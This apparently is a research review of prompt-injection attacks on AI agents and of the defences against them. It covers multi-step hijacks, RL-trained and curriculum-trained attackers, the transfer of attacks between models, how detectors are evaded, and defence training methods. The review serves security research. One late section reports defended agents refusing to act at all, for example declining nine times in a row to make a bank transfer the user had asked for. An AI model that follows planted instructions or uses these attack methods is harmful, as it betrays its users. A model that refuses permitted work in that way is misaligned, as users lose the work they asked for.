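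In one case, the agent had to reconcile a shop's refunds. Normally, it issued two approved refunds and noted that a third customer had already received one. In the attacked run, the attacker added a single false claim to a payment system's response, that this earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the shop's records. They matched, which made the claim look sound, and the agent paid the customer another $3,612.59. It listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

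Liu, Han and colleagues confirmed 479 such attacks and counted the material steps in each, meaning those where the agent took in, passed on or acted on the planted content. Of these attacks, 62 had two material steps, 237 had three, and 180 had four or more. The runs averaged about 25 tool calls, and in 81% of them the agent also completed the user's task. Because the researchers kept only successful attacks with at least two material steps, the figures show that such hijacks are possible, but not how often they succeed or whether success falls with length.

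The number of steps an attacker controls depends heavily on how a step is defined. A run of 25 tool calls may include only three that matter to the attacker. A hijack that forwards 200 emails one at a time takes hundreds of steps, but the agent makes a single bad decision and repeats it. Getting an agent to take a hundred different actions, each depending on the last, would be much harder. OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of steps" could describe either kind of hijack.

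Longer attacks also give the defender more chances to detect them. The 479 runs contained 1,140 messages and tool calls that advanced the attack, or more than two per run. Liu, Han and colleagues built a checker that examines each action before the agent takes it and traces what influenced it. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the checker flagged 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly flagged 6% to 8% of the others. An attack with twenty such actions would have to pass this check twenty times, although a checker that misses one action may well miss others like it.

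### Longer goals and longer tasks

An attack can be long because the attacker's goal takes many steps or because the user's task does, and the two have opposite effects. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both with a browser agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. In a preliminary experiment, the attacker used one planted text to ask the agent to make a detour and then return to its task. The agent completed detours of several steps less often than detours of one step. This fits the arithmetic, but comparing short and long detours cannot show how quickly success falls as detours get longer.

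The main experiment kept the attacker's goals the same and varied the length of the user's task. The user asked a question whose answer lay six, eight or ten clicks into a website. The attacker wanted the agent to leave for a restricted area and do something harmful there, such as creating an access token on a simplified copy of GitLab. A prompted model wrote up to three fixed texts in advance for pages along the way. Together, these texts presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's job.

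| Clicks in the user's task | Runs diverted at some point | Runs that completed the attacker's goal | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 67% |
| 8 | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 67% |
| 10 | 23 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 70% |

The attack succeeded more often in longer user tasks because more runs were diverted, which raised h in the formula. Once diverted, the agent finished the attacker's goal about two-thirds of the time, regardless of how long the user's task was. The rest of the formula therefore did not change, though 24 cases per row may be too few to show modest differences.

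The same data give a rough estimate of the attacker's success rate per step. Hijacked runs in the web tests averaged about 17 steps and unaffected ones about 10, so the detour added roughly seven. A two-thirds completion rate over seven steps implies a success rate of about 94% per step. At that rate, an attacker would complete a hundred-step goal less than 1% of the time.

The rate per step may not stay constant, however. Liu, Pan and colleagues gave the agent browsing histories of different lengths and asked what it would do next. The agent was generally more likely to continue along the same path when the history was longer, even if the path was wrong. If hijacked agents behave this way, q rises as the attack goes on, and the attacker does better than estimated. Longer histories also made the agent less able to confirm that a correct path was correct, but better at recognising a wrong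 one, because the file names near the end made the mistake more obvious.

On the longest GitLab tasks, Liu, Pan and colleagues added a warning to every tool result. The attacker still diverted the agent in 22 of 24 runs, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 3, compared with 16 without the warning. When they instead restated the user's goal at each turn and told the agent to ignore anything else, the attacker diverted it in all 24 runs, but it again completed the attacker's goal in only 3. The reminders barely changed how often the agent took a first wrong step but made it much less likely to keep going, which suggests that a hijacked agent does reconsider along the way. Part of the drop may reflect lower competence, because the agent also completed the user's task less often, in 14 and 12 runs respectively, compared with 18 without the reminders.

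The staged attack's three texts were not always much better than one. On the longest GitLab tasks, a single text whose author knew the user's request achieved the attacker's goal in 14 of 24 runs, compared with 16 for the staged attack. On the shortest tasks, the gap was wider, with 7 successes for the single text and 12 for the staged attack. In a separate set of file-browsing tasks, the agent had to find a sensitive file, read it and send its contents with an email tool that the user's task never required. Four single-text attacks sometimes diverted the agent but never achieved this goal, whereas the staged attack achieved it in 5 of 20 single attempts. The staged texts also drew on the surrounding pages and were worded differently, so their number may explain only part of the advantage.

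### Whether it helps to keep intervening

If hijacked agents reconsider, an attacker should benefit from staying in contact with them. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) used RL to train an attacker called Slingshot that could do this. Slingshot talks to an agent that has tools and tries to get the agent to misuse them. It has no tools itself, and it is more like a malicious user than the author of a planted email. On 41 held-out tasks that the target nearly always refused, the trained attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts and the untrained one in 1.7%.

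The attacker model learned to issue short, forceful commands of about 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate persuasion. With up to three turns, its success rate in training peaked at 77.4%, compared with 73.1% for a version limited to one. When the researchers removed a penalty for gibberish, the attacker often filled all the available space with repetition rather than a longer plan.

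Slingshot's training gave it little incentive to spread an attack over several turns. Three turns left little room for gradual persuasion, and at least some of the goals needed only one tool call. The reward also shrank whenever the conversation contained a refusal, so an attacker that probed first and adapted later would have earned less if the target refused a probe. Slingshot's short commands succeeded in at most 1% of attempts against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 3. Nellessen and Kachman did not train Slingshot against those models, so their results cannot show whether using several turns would have worked better.

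In AgentLAB, which has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, task injection succeeded much more often when the attacker could plant more texts. Jiang and colleagues found that its success rate against GPT-4o rose to about 80% as the limit increased to five texts. Against the open model Qwen-3, the rate levelled off at about 90% after three. The extra texts can supply intermediate steps. If the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent, an instruction to search the mailbox makes the email look like a natural next step. StepJack, an attack that *Conartist* (2026) adapts for tests on computer-using agents, similarly splits a malicious goal into instructions that each look harmless.

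These studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A short command is enough when the agent can reach the attacker's goal directly, while several texts help when the goal is far from what the user asked for. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that each extra stage in a split attack is another place where it can fail, though the paper studies attacks by a malicious user and has no RL-trained attacker.

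AgentLAB's figures need careful interpretation because its attacker is a prompted model, developers have since replaced the commercial models it tested, and the user is the attacker in two of its five attack types. The paper gives an overall success rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the rates for the five types average 60.2%, and those for the three indirect types average 49%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single attacks do not reliably stop long ones, but their results are more mixed, as the success rates of the three indirect attacks against GPT-5.1 show.

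| Attack | No defence | User's request repeated each round | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective drifting | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Task injection | 21.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% |

The detector, a small classifier that looks for malicious instructions in tool results, worked well against the first two attacks. It also cut the success rate of task injection against Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%, so splitting the attack across several texts usually did not hide it. The detector was less effective against memory poisoning, in which planted notes look like the user's own preferences. Repeating the user's request was almost useless against task injection, perhaps because that attack adds a second task without contradicting the first. In the WebTrap tests, the more effective reminders also included an instruction to ignore other instructions.

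A trained attacker would probably do better against the detector, since RL-Hammer learned to evade a different detector completely when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for doing so.

A system-level defence can stop an attack without recognising it. *ROPE* (2026) enforces rules about where the values in a tool call come from, and it stopped all of AgentLAB's released task-injection cases on the three models tested. Staging an attack can change what the agent reads and when, but it doesn't change where a value came from, such as an account number in a stranger's email. AgentLAB's attacker had not trained against this defence, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules have no mistakes.

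Repeated attempts can also help an attacker who never controls many steps in a row. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave attacker models up to 15 rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each round was a fresh attempt in a new session, where the target had no memory of earlier rounds but the attacker remembered them all. The targets answered in text without running any tools. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 rounds.

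The rise is larger than chance alone would produce. About 0.3% of first rounds succeeded across the three targets. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 5% of the time, but the combined success rate was 11.4%. In a separate test, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not.

In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues found that the advantage shrank when the target kept its history too, which cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. The rate was 14.8% when they also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation. An attacker who intervenes repeatedly in one long run may face the same difficulty, because each new text gives the agent another reason to be suspicious. Someone who can plant an email and wait for a new session avoids this problem.

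### Tens of steps or hundreds

OpenAI's claim is about what its attacker can do, so a single hundred-step hijack would make the claim true. The December post does not say how often such hijacks succeed, and none of the studies discussed here reports how success changes as the attacker's goal grows from, say, ten steps to a hundred.

The lower end of the range is believable. Claude Code and Codex carried planted content through runs of about 25 tool calls, and the WebTrap agent made detours within runs of about 17 steps, but in both cases only a few steps served the attacker. No outside experiment described here comes close to a hundred dependent steps, and the WebTrap estimate of 94% per step would make a chain that long very rare.

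The estimate does not refute the claim, because the OpenAI attacker could do three things that the WebTrap attacker could not: test its text in a simulator, read the target's reasoning, and learn from reward at the end of a complete attack. Such training favours whatever wording keeps the agent working towards the attacker's goal until it is complete, which might include the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. The agent OpenAI targeted may also have been better at long tasks.

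A fairly simple experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would first have the user openly request attacker goals of different lengths, to measure how often the agent can complete them, and then plant the same goals as injections. Suppose the agent completes 90% of ten-step goals and 60% of hundred-step goals for its user. If the planted versions succeed 45% and 30% of the time, the attacker loses half of the possible successes at either length, which means the agent keeps the goal once it has adopted it. If they succeed 45% and 2% of the time, the agent is abandoning the attacker's goal along the way, and a long hijack would need either repeated intervention or very many attempts.

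## Whether resistance to one attacker holds against the next

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 until its own attacker rarely succeeded against the model, but criminals will use methods that OpenAI has never seen. Some researchers study this problem by attacking published defences with stronger methods than the designers used, while others train an attacker on one model and try it on another.

### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

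In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get forbidden content). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to break each defence. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, rather than how much computation it would take to break.

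| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | RL | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | RL | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | RL | Every case tested |
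| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | RL | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | Search | 95% |

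Meta-SecAlign shows how misleading the original tests could be. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had succeeded against it only 2% of the time.

Only four of the 12 results come from RL attacks, and none of those four tests involved an agent using tools. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and in the StruQ and DataSentinel tests the model only had to give a text answer. The search method and human contestants broke the other eight defences, which were tested on AgentDojo. The paper is strong evidence that adaptive attackers could beat the defences of 2025, but it contains little about RL-trained attackers against working agents.

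The RL attackers also had generous conditions. Each received the part of the defence's paper that explains how the defence works. Each had 32 sessions per test case, and in every session it could revise its text over five rounds after seeing the target's output and a score.

Even so, the automated attacks missed some weaknesses that people found. More than 500 people entered the accompanying competition, and collectively they beat every challenge. On a selection of cases attempted by both the search method and the contestants, the search method succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%.

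Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of defences such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign to training with fixed or weak attacks. They compare this with research on image classifiers, where only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. This supports OpenAI's decision to train against a learning attacker, but it also suggests that the resulting protection may not extend to kinds of attack that attacker didn't use. DataSentinel's detector failed even though it had also been trained against optimised attacks.

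### What a score of zero can hide

By 2026, the published RL methods could still break older models but not some of the newest. In *Climbing the Hill*, released in September, Yin and colleagues used PISmith and RL-Hammer to train attackers directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each attacker then had ten attempts at each of the 560 AgentDyn cases, and every attempt failed.

That could mean that the target is secure or that the attackers had learned nothing, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. An attacker that initially succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 1,000 attempts (125 groups of eight) to produce one group it can learn from. If it initially succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about a million.

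Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Because of it, a final score of zero could mean either that the target resists everything this kind of attacker could learn to write, or that the attacker never found a first success and changed little during training.

### Training on progressively harder targets

Yin and colleagues solved the problem with curriculum learning, in which a model practises on easy problems before hard ones. They kept the attacker's tasks the same and changed only the target. They used PISmith to train their attacker, an open model with 4 billion parameters, against one target, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training against the next.

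Even when targets are ordered from weak to strong, each new one can bring back the cold start unless the attacker can already beat it occasionally. Before each stage, the procedure therefore freezes the attacker, measures its success rate against the available targets, and chooses the hardest one it can sometimes hijack.

The stage against Terra shows that RL can start from very few successes. After training only on the older GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra on 180 GitHub cases. After further training against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, spread over 11 of the 180 cases. Those few successes gave RL something to reinforce, and training against Terra then raised the share of cases the attacker could break to 45% on the full benchmark.

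| Order of training targets | ASR@1 / ASR@10 against Luna | ASR@1 / ASR@10 against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final target from the start (PISmith or RL-Hammer) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Not reported | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

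The attacker's final ASR@10 against Luna depended heavily on its first target. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano reduced it from 87.5% to 1.4%, even though the attacker had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini well.

To find the reason, Yin and colleagues compared what the attackers wrote for one test case. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly cancelled the user's task and demanded something else, a kind of conflict that a robust model has learned to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of it. Attacks from later stages took the same approach but were shorter and less forceful. Training against a very weak target can therefore reward a style that fails against robust models, while training against a somewhat stronger one rewards a style that the attacker can keep improving. One example cannot establish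 the cause, but this explanation fits the results. It also fits the gap in the instruction hierarchy's rule for conflicts, which does not exclude an extra action that is compatible with the user's task.

Terra's failures were concentrated in particular cases, as the gap between its ASR@1 and ASR@10 indicates. The attacker broke 45% of the cases, and its average success rate in those was about 41% per attempt. The type of task does not explain the concentration, because it also appears among the GitHub cases alone. The attacker's success rate there was 29.2% per attempt. If all the GitHub cases were equally vulnerable, it would have broken 97% of them within ten attempts, but it broke only 58.3%.

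The other cases may also be vulnerable. If an attack had a 1% chance of working in one of them, ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. An attacker who could make hundreds of attempts would probably succeed in some of them.

The overall figures include the 180 GitHub cases the attacker trained on. The attacker had not seen the 380 shopping and daily-life cases, and it succeeded on about 39% of those tested against Terra. Letting Terra reason for longer helped only slightly, reducing the overall ASR@10 from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high effort.

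On AgentDojo, which the attacker had never trained on, its success against Terra varied widely by setting. The attacker broke 91.4% of the Slack cases within ten attempts but only 17.7% of the office workspace cases. The attacker trained to beat Luna did much better against Luna itself, succeeding in 41.7% of cases across the suite with one attempt and 72.5% within ten.

### Moving the attacker to models it has never seen

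Yin and colleagues then tested the Terra attacker, without further training, on six other models. Five were ordinary models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and two Chinese developers. The sixth was a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that Peng, Lian and colleagues had trained to resist adaptive injections (*SecOPD*, 2026).

| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10 outside the GitHub cases |
|---|---|---|---|
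| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 91% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 32% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20% |

Before training, the same attacker model failed in every attempt against five of the six models and broke 0.2% of cases against the sixth, Muse-Spark-1.2. The curriculum evidently taught it something more general than Terra's weaknesses. The attacker broke slightly more cases against GPT-6-Luna (47.3%) than against Terra (45.0%), the model it had trained on, even though GPT-6-Luna belongs to a newer series.

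Transfer was less complete than it appears from the overall figures. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker broke 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases, so a large part of its skill was specific to the tasks it had trained on. Several of the six targets are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. None is from Anthropic, and none is among the largest GPT-6 or Gemini models, which may resist better.

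A partly successful attacker is also a good starting point for more training. Yin and colleagues trained the Terra attacker further against Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. They didn't need a new curriculum because the attacker already had enough successes to learn from.

Meta then released Muse-Spark-1.3 and reported that it resisted injections better. The results partly support this, since the original Terra attacker's ASR@10 fell from 35.5% against version 1.2 to 22.0% against version 1.3. But the improvement looks small against the attacker that had trained on version 1.2, which still succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3 without any training on it.

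### Whether these results contradict OpenAI's

OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 in several versions. According to Yin and colleagues, Terra is more robust than Luna, and Sol is the most robust but costs considerably more to query. OpenAI's best-known figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, is for Sol against direct injections by GPT-Red. The high attack success rates in *Climbing the Hill* are for Luna and Terra against indirect injections by a different attacker, so they do not contradict it.

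Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, but they tested the frozen Terra attacker on it and measured an ASR@1 of 2.9% and an ASR@10 of 7.3%. OpenAI's most comparable result is an ASR below 4% for new indirect attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the human competition's scenarios. The tests use different tasks but suggest a similar level of resistance, and both rates are far higher than one in 2,000.

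The 7.3% came from an attacker that had not trained against Sol, and it could rise a good deal with training. On the GitHub cases, the Terra attacker had an ASR@1 of 7.9% and an ASR@10 of 16.7% against Sol. The attacker that entered the Terra stage started at 1.9% and 6.1% against Terra on the same cases. Training against Sol would therefore begin with more successes to learn from than training against Terra did. Yin and colleagues present this as a sign that the curriculum could continue, but they do not predict the final result.

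The findings weaken any inference from OpenAI's announcement that developers can use every GPT-5.6 model with similar confidence. If Luna and Terra had the same training against GPT-Red as Sol, it gave them limited protection against an attacker trained differently. If they had less of that training, that may explain their weakness. Either way, Sol's figures are a poor guide to the risk of using a cheaper version.

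### Three defences tested against trained attackers

Since *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared, some researchers have begun to test their own defences against attackers trained with RL. Three new training methods did much better than Meta-SecAlign or similar earlier approaches. SecOPD later underwent several more tests.

Peng and colleagues designed SecOPD to give more precise feedback during training. Suppose that an agent summarises the user's email correctly but also starts to forward the tax documents. Ordinary RL gives the whole response one score, which doesn't show which part was wrong. SecOPD scores every token (a word or part of a word) by comparing the agent with a frozen copy of the original model. The agent reads the email with the injection in it, while the copy reads the same email without the injection. The score for the token z at position t is

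A_t = log π_copy(z_t | clean input) − log π_agent(z_t | attacked input).

The copy never reads the injection, so the injection cannot hijack it. If the agent and the copy both give a word in the summary a probability of 50%, the word's score is zero. If the agent gives the first word of the forwarding action a probability of 40% and the copy gives it 0.1%, the score is about −6, and training makes that word much less likely.

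Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and gave it ten attempts at each of 1,024 text tasks. The attackers succeeded on 97.9% of tasks against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against a version trained with ordinary RL, and 9.0% against SecOPD. The training data consisted mostly of simple injections placed at the beginning or end of a text. Better feedback apparently let the model learn more from these weak attacks than Nasr and colleagues' work would suggest.

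A month after SecOPD appeared, Yin and colleagues reported that the Terra attacker broke it in 87.1% of AgentDyn cases. Both the tasks and the attacker had changed, so either could have contributed to the rise from 9.0%. Working as an agent may have made the model more vulnerable. But simple attacks still rarely worked on AgentDyn. A fixed template succeeded 3.6% of the time, and the untrained attacker model failed in all 5,600 attempts. The attacker's earlier training on hard targets was therefore probably an important cause of the gap.

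The untrained attacker's complete failure suggests that a more conventional test, in which an attacker is trained from scratch against SecOPD on AgentDyn, could easily have met a cold start and produced a score near zero. The defence would then have looked almost perfect. Peng and colleagues had warned that more advanced attacks might break their model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, instead taught an agent from its own mistakes. They inserted injections into recordings of agents doing tasks correctly and sampled three possible next actions from the agent being trained, some of which followed the injection. A stronger model then wrote a short explanation of the user's goal, the injection, and why the correct action was better than the ones the agent had proposed. They trained the agent on the explanation and the correct action together.

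Wang and colleagues trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each target and tested the attackers on 100 InjecAgent cases, each of which involves a single decision. For models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 98.5% with no defence, 69.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 17.5% with self-reflection. For Qwen3-8B, self-reflection reduced the rate from 59.5% to 17.0%.

The defense depended on using the agent's own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with the agent's proposed actions but kept the explanations of the goal and the injection, the attacker succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 65.0% of cases, which was no improvement over the undefended model.

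These figures come from the last round of attacker training, which is not always the attacker's best. Against the self-reflecting Llama model, the success rate peaked at 26.5% in the 13th of 20 rounds, and a real attacker could keep the best version. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rate was highest in the final round, so longer training might have raised it further.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tried to make a model react to an attacked text as if the injection were absent. They compared two ways of doing this. The first trains the model's output, so that it reproduces the answer it would have given to the clean text. The second trains its internal activations. It minimises the squared distance between the activations for the attacked and clean texts over the last few tokens before the model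 starts to respond:

L = Σ_layers Σ_positions ‖h_trained(attacked) − h_original(clean)‖².

These last few tokens, typically about six, are identical in both versions. The method therefore doesn't need to supervise the long reasoning that follows.

Shah and colleagues trained an RL attacker against each version of five reasoning models. The attacker succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate was 57.4% after output training and 37.0% after activation training. Activation training also did better on three of the other models, though neither method protected one of them, Gemma-4-E4B-it, well. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training gave more protection but reduced the model's ordinary performance. All of these injection tests used a single text exchange, with no agent or tools.

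In each of the three studies, at least one fixed-attack test favoured a different defence from the test with a trained attacker.

| Model and defences compared | ASR with fixed attacks | ASR with a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B: SecOPD / ordinary RL | 4.7% / 0.7% | 9.0% / 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: self-reflection / Meta-SecAlign | 1.3% / 0.95% | 17.5% / 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: activation training / output training | 29.6% / 4.4% | 37.0% / 57.4% |

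The two columns use different tasks, which may explain some of the reversals. SecOPD, for example, also beat ordinary RL against fixed attacks on the text tasks used for its PISmith test. Still, in every comparison, the defence that did better in the first column did worse against a trained attacker.

### Why more attacks can train a weaker agent

In an experiment in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training on the larger collection of attacks usually produced the agent that was easier to hijack, so the attacker with the most successes may not supply the best training examples. Zorz (2026) reported on the experiment in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

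He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small models on AgentDyn and saved every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer broke 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful injections, while PISmith broke 69% and produced 7,132. They then trained the models on each collection, using either RL or supervised training, and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases. Each model faced one fixed attack and two kinds of search, none of which had appeared in its training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column shows the result with attacks from their own system, PIPETTE.

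| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer's. These comparisons are between two collections, so they don't show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training. The evidence is also weaker than "three of four" suggests. With 40 cases, each hijack adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate, so the first row is a difference of 19 hijacks to 11, but the other rows differ by only one or two. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. As Zorz notes, He and colleagues also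 picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random selection.

He et al. think the attackers kept repeating themselves. Once an RL attacker finds a strategy that works, it can earn more reward by applying that strategy to new tasks than by looking for another. PISmith reduces its reward for variety as its success rate rises, which makes repetition more likely. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one strategy may learn to resist that strategy and little else.

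A language model described in general terms how each successful injection redirected the agent. A mathematical method then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, and another language model graded their coverage, meaning how well they explained attacks from a separate collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's coverage stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, even though PISmith kept collecting successful attacks.

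PIPETTE uses this measure as a reward:

r = s × (1 − E)

where s is one if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails, and E is the share of the attack that known strategies explain. A successful attack that merely rewords an old strategy has an E close to one and earns almost no bonus. If known strategies explain only half of it, the bonus is 0.5. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The system regularly updates the list, so the attacker cannot keep collecting the bonus for the same discovery. This avoids the main weakness of the variety rewards that Wen and colleagues tried for RL-Hammer, which the attacker could satisfy by changing a few words.

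With this reward, coverage rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama, and the resulting collections trained the most robust agent in all four settings. These collections were also the largest, with 8,299 and 2,112 attacks, so a large number of attacks is not harmful in itself. The problem with PISmith's collection was probably that the agent learned the same thing from so many of its attacks. He et al. acknowledge that they have not ruled out other causes or checked the grader against human judgements.

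The complete PIPETTE system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's goal. On Qwen3.6-27B, the two search methods succeeded in 40% and 70% of the 40 cases against the undefended model, 15% and 30% against SecOPD, and 2.5% and 5.0% against PIPETTE. PIPETTE's worst result was on GPT-OSS-20B, where one search method succeeded in 10% of cases, down from 92.5% before the training.

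A stronger search might succeed much more often. He and colleagues followed the search method of Nasr and colleagues, but used a model with 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, where Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weaker search succeeded in 12.5% of cases against Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, while Nasr and colleagues had reported 96% in their own test of Meta-SecAlign. Part of that gap may come from the small Llama model's limited ability to carry out the attacker's tasks, since the search succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even without a defence. He and colleagues did not test PIPETTE's agents against any attacker trained with RL, including the kind that exposed SecOPD's weakness, which had first trained on harder targets.

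PIPETTE also makes only one pass, collecting attacks on the original model and then training the agent on them. The new agent may have new weaknesses, and finding them would take a second round. He and colleagues expect a second round to be difficult, because an attacker starting from scratch might succeed too rarely against the improved agent to learn anything. A developer would then face the same cold start as Yin and colleagues, and could apply the same remedy by keeping earlier, weaker versions of the agent for the next attacker to practice on.

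## What the defences cost in long tasks

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how much work the agent still gets done, since a developer could prevent every hijack by switching the agent off. This measure matters more as tasks get longer, because a defence that acts at every step has more chances to go wrong.

### Wrong stops over fifty steps

Suppose a defence wrongly stops a harmless step with probability f, whatever happened before. The chance that it interrupts a harmless task of n steps at least once is

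1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When f is 1%, the defence interrupts 7% of seven-step tasks, 39% of fifty-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. To interrupt no more than 5% of fifty-step tasks, it could wrongly stop only about one step in 1,000. Existing checkers raise false alarms far more often than that. The one that Liu, Han and colleagues built for coding agents wrongly flagged 6% to 8% of harmless actions. At that rate, between 79% and 88% of harmless runs with 25 tool calls would have at least one false alarm.

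In practice, errors tend to cluster. A detector that wrongly flags invoices as attacks will stop nearly every task that involves an invoice and few others. It interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but the agent may never be able to finish the ones that are interrupted. A wrong stop wastes one step if a second attempt works, but the agent fails the whole task if the same error recurs at every attempt.

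### Small agents that refused to start

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found many such repeated errors in agents with defence training. They gave AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and allowed ten steps per task. Some of the models were trained with StruQ, some with SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer a safe response to a hijacked one, and one with Meta SecAlign, a later version from Meta. The tasks contained no real attacks, but Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results.

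| Model | Defence training | No valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

The added phrases cannot explain the failed first actions, because the agents had not yet read any tool results. StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls, while SecAlign models refused to act. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly report from a documents folder. The undefended Llama found it in two steps. The SecAlign version said it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. In another task, Mistral with SecAlign checked a bank balance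 and then declined nine times to make the transfer the user had requested.

If the SecAlign version of Llama had refused independently each time with a 47% chance, it would almost never have refused ten times in a row. The StruQ version of Llama recovered much more often. It failed at the first action in 77% of tasks but ran out of steps in only 20%, so most of those failures used up little more than a step.

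The paper's abstract exaggerates the effect by contrasting a 99% timeout rate with 13% for undefended models. The 99% is for Mistral and the 13% is for Llama, and Mistral already ran out of steps in half of its tasks without any defence. SecAlign doubled Mistral's timeouts and nearly tripled Llama's. Reported completions and timeouts add up to 100% in every row, so either no agent finished with a wrong answer or, as seems more likely, the paper counts any finish as a completion. If so, the experiment shows whether the agents finished in time but not whether they did the job correctly.

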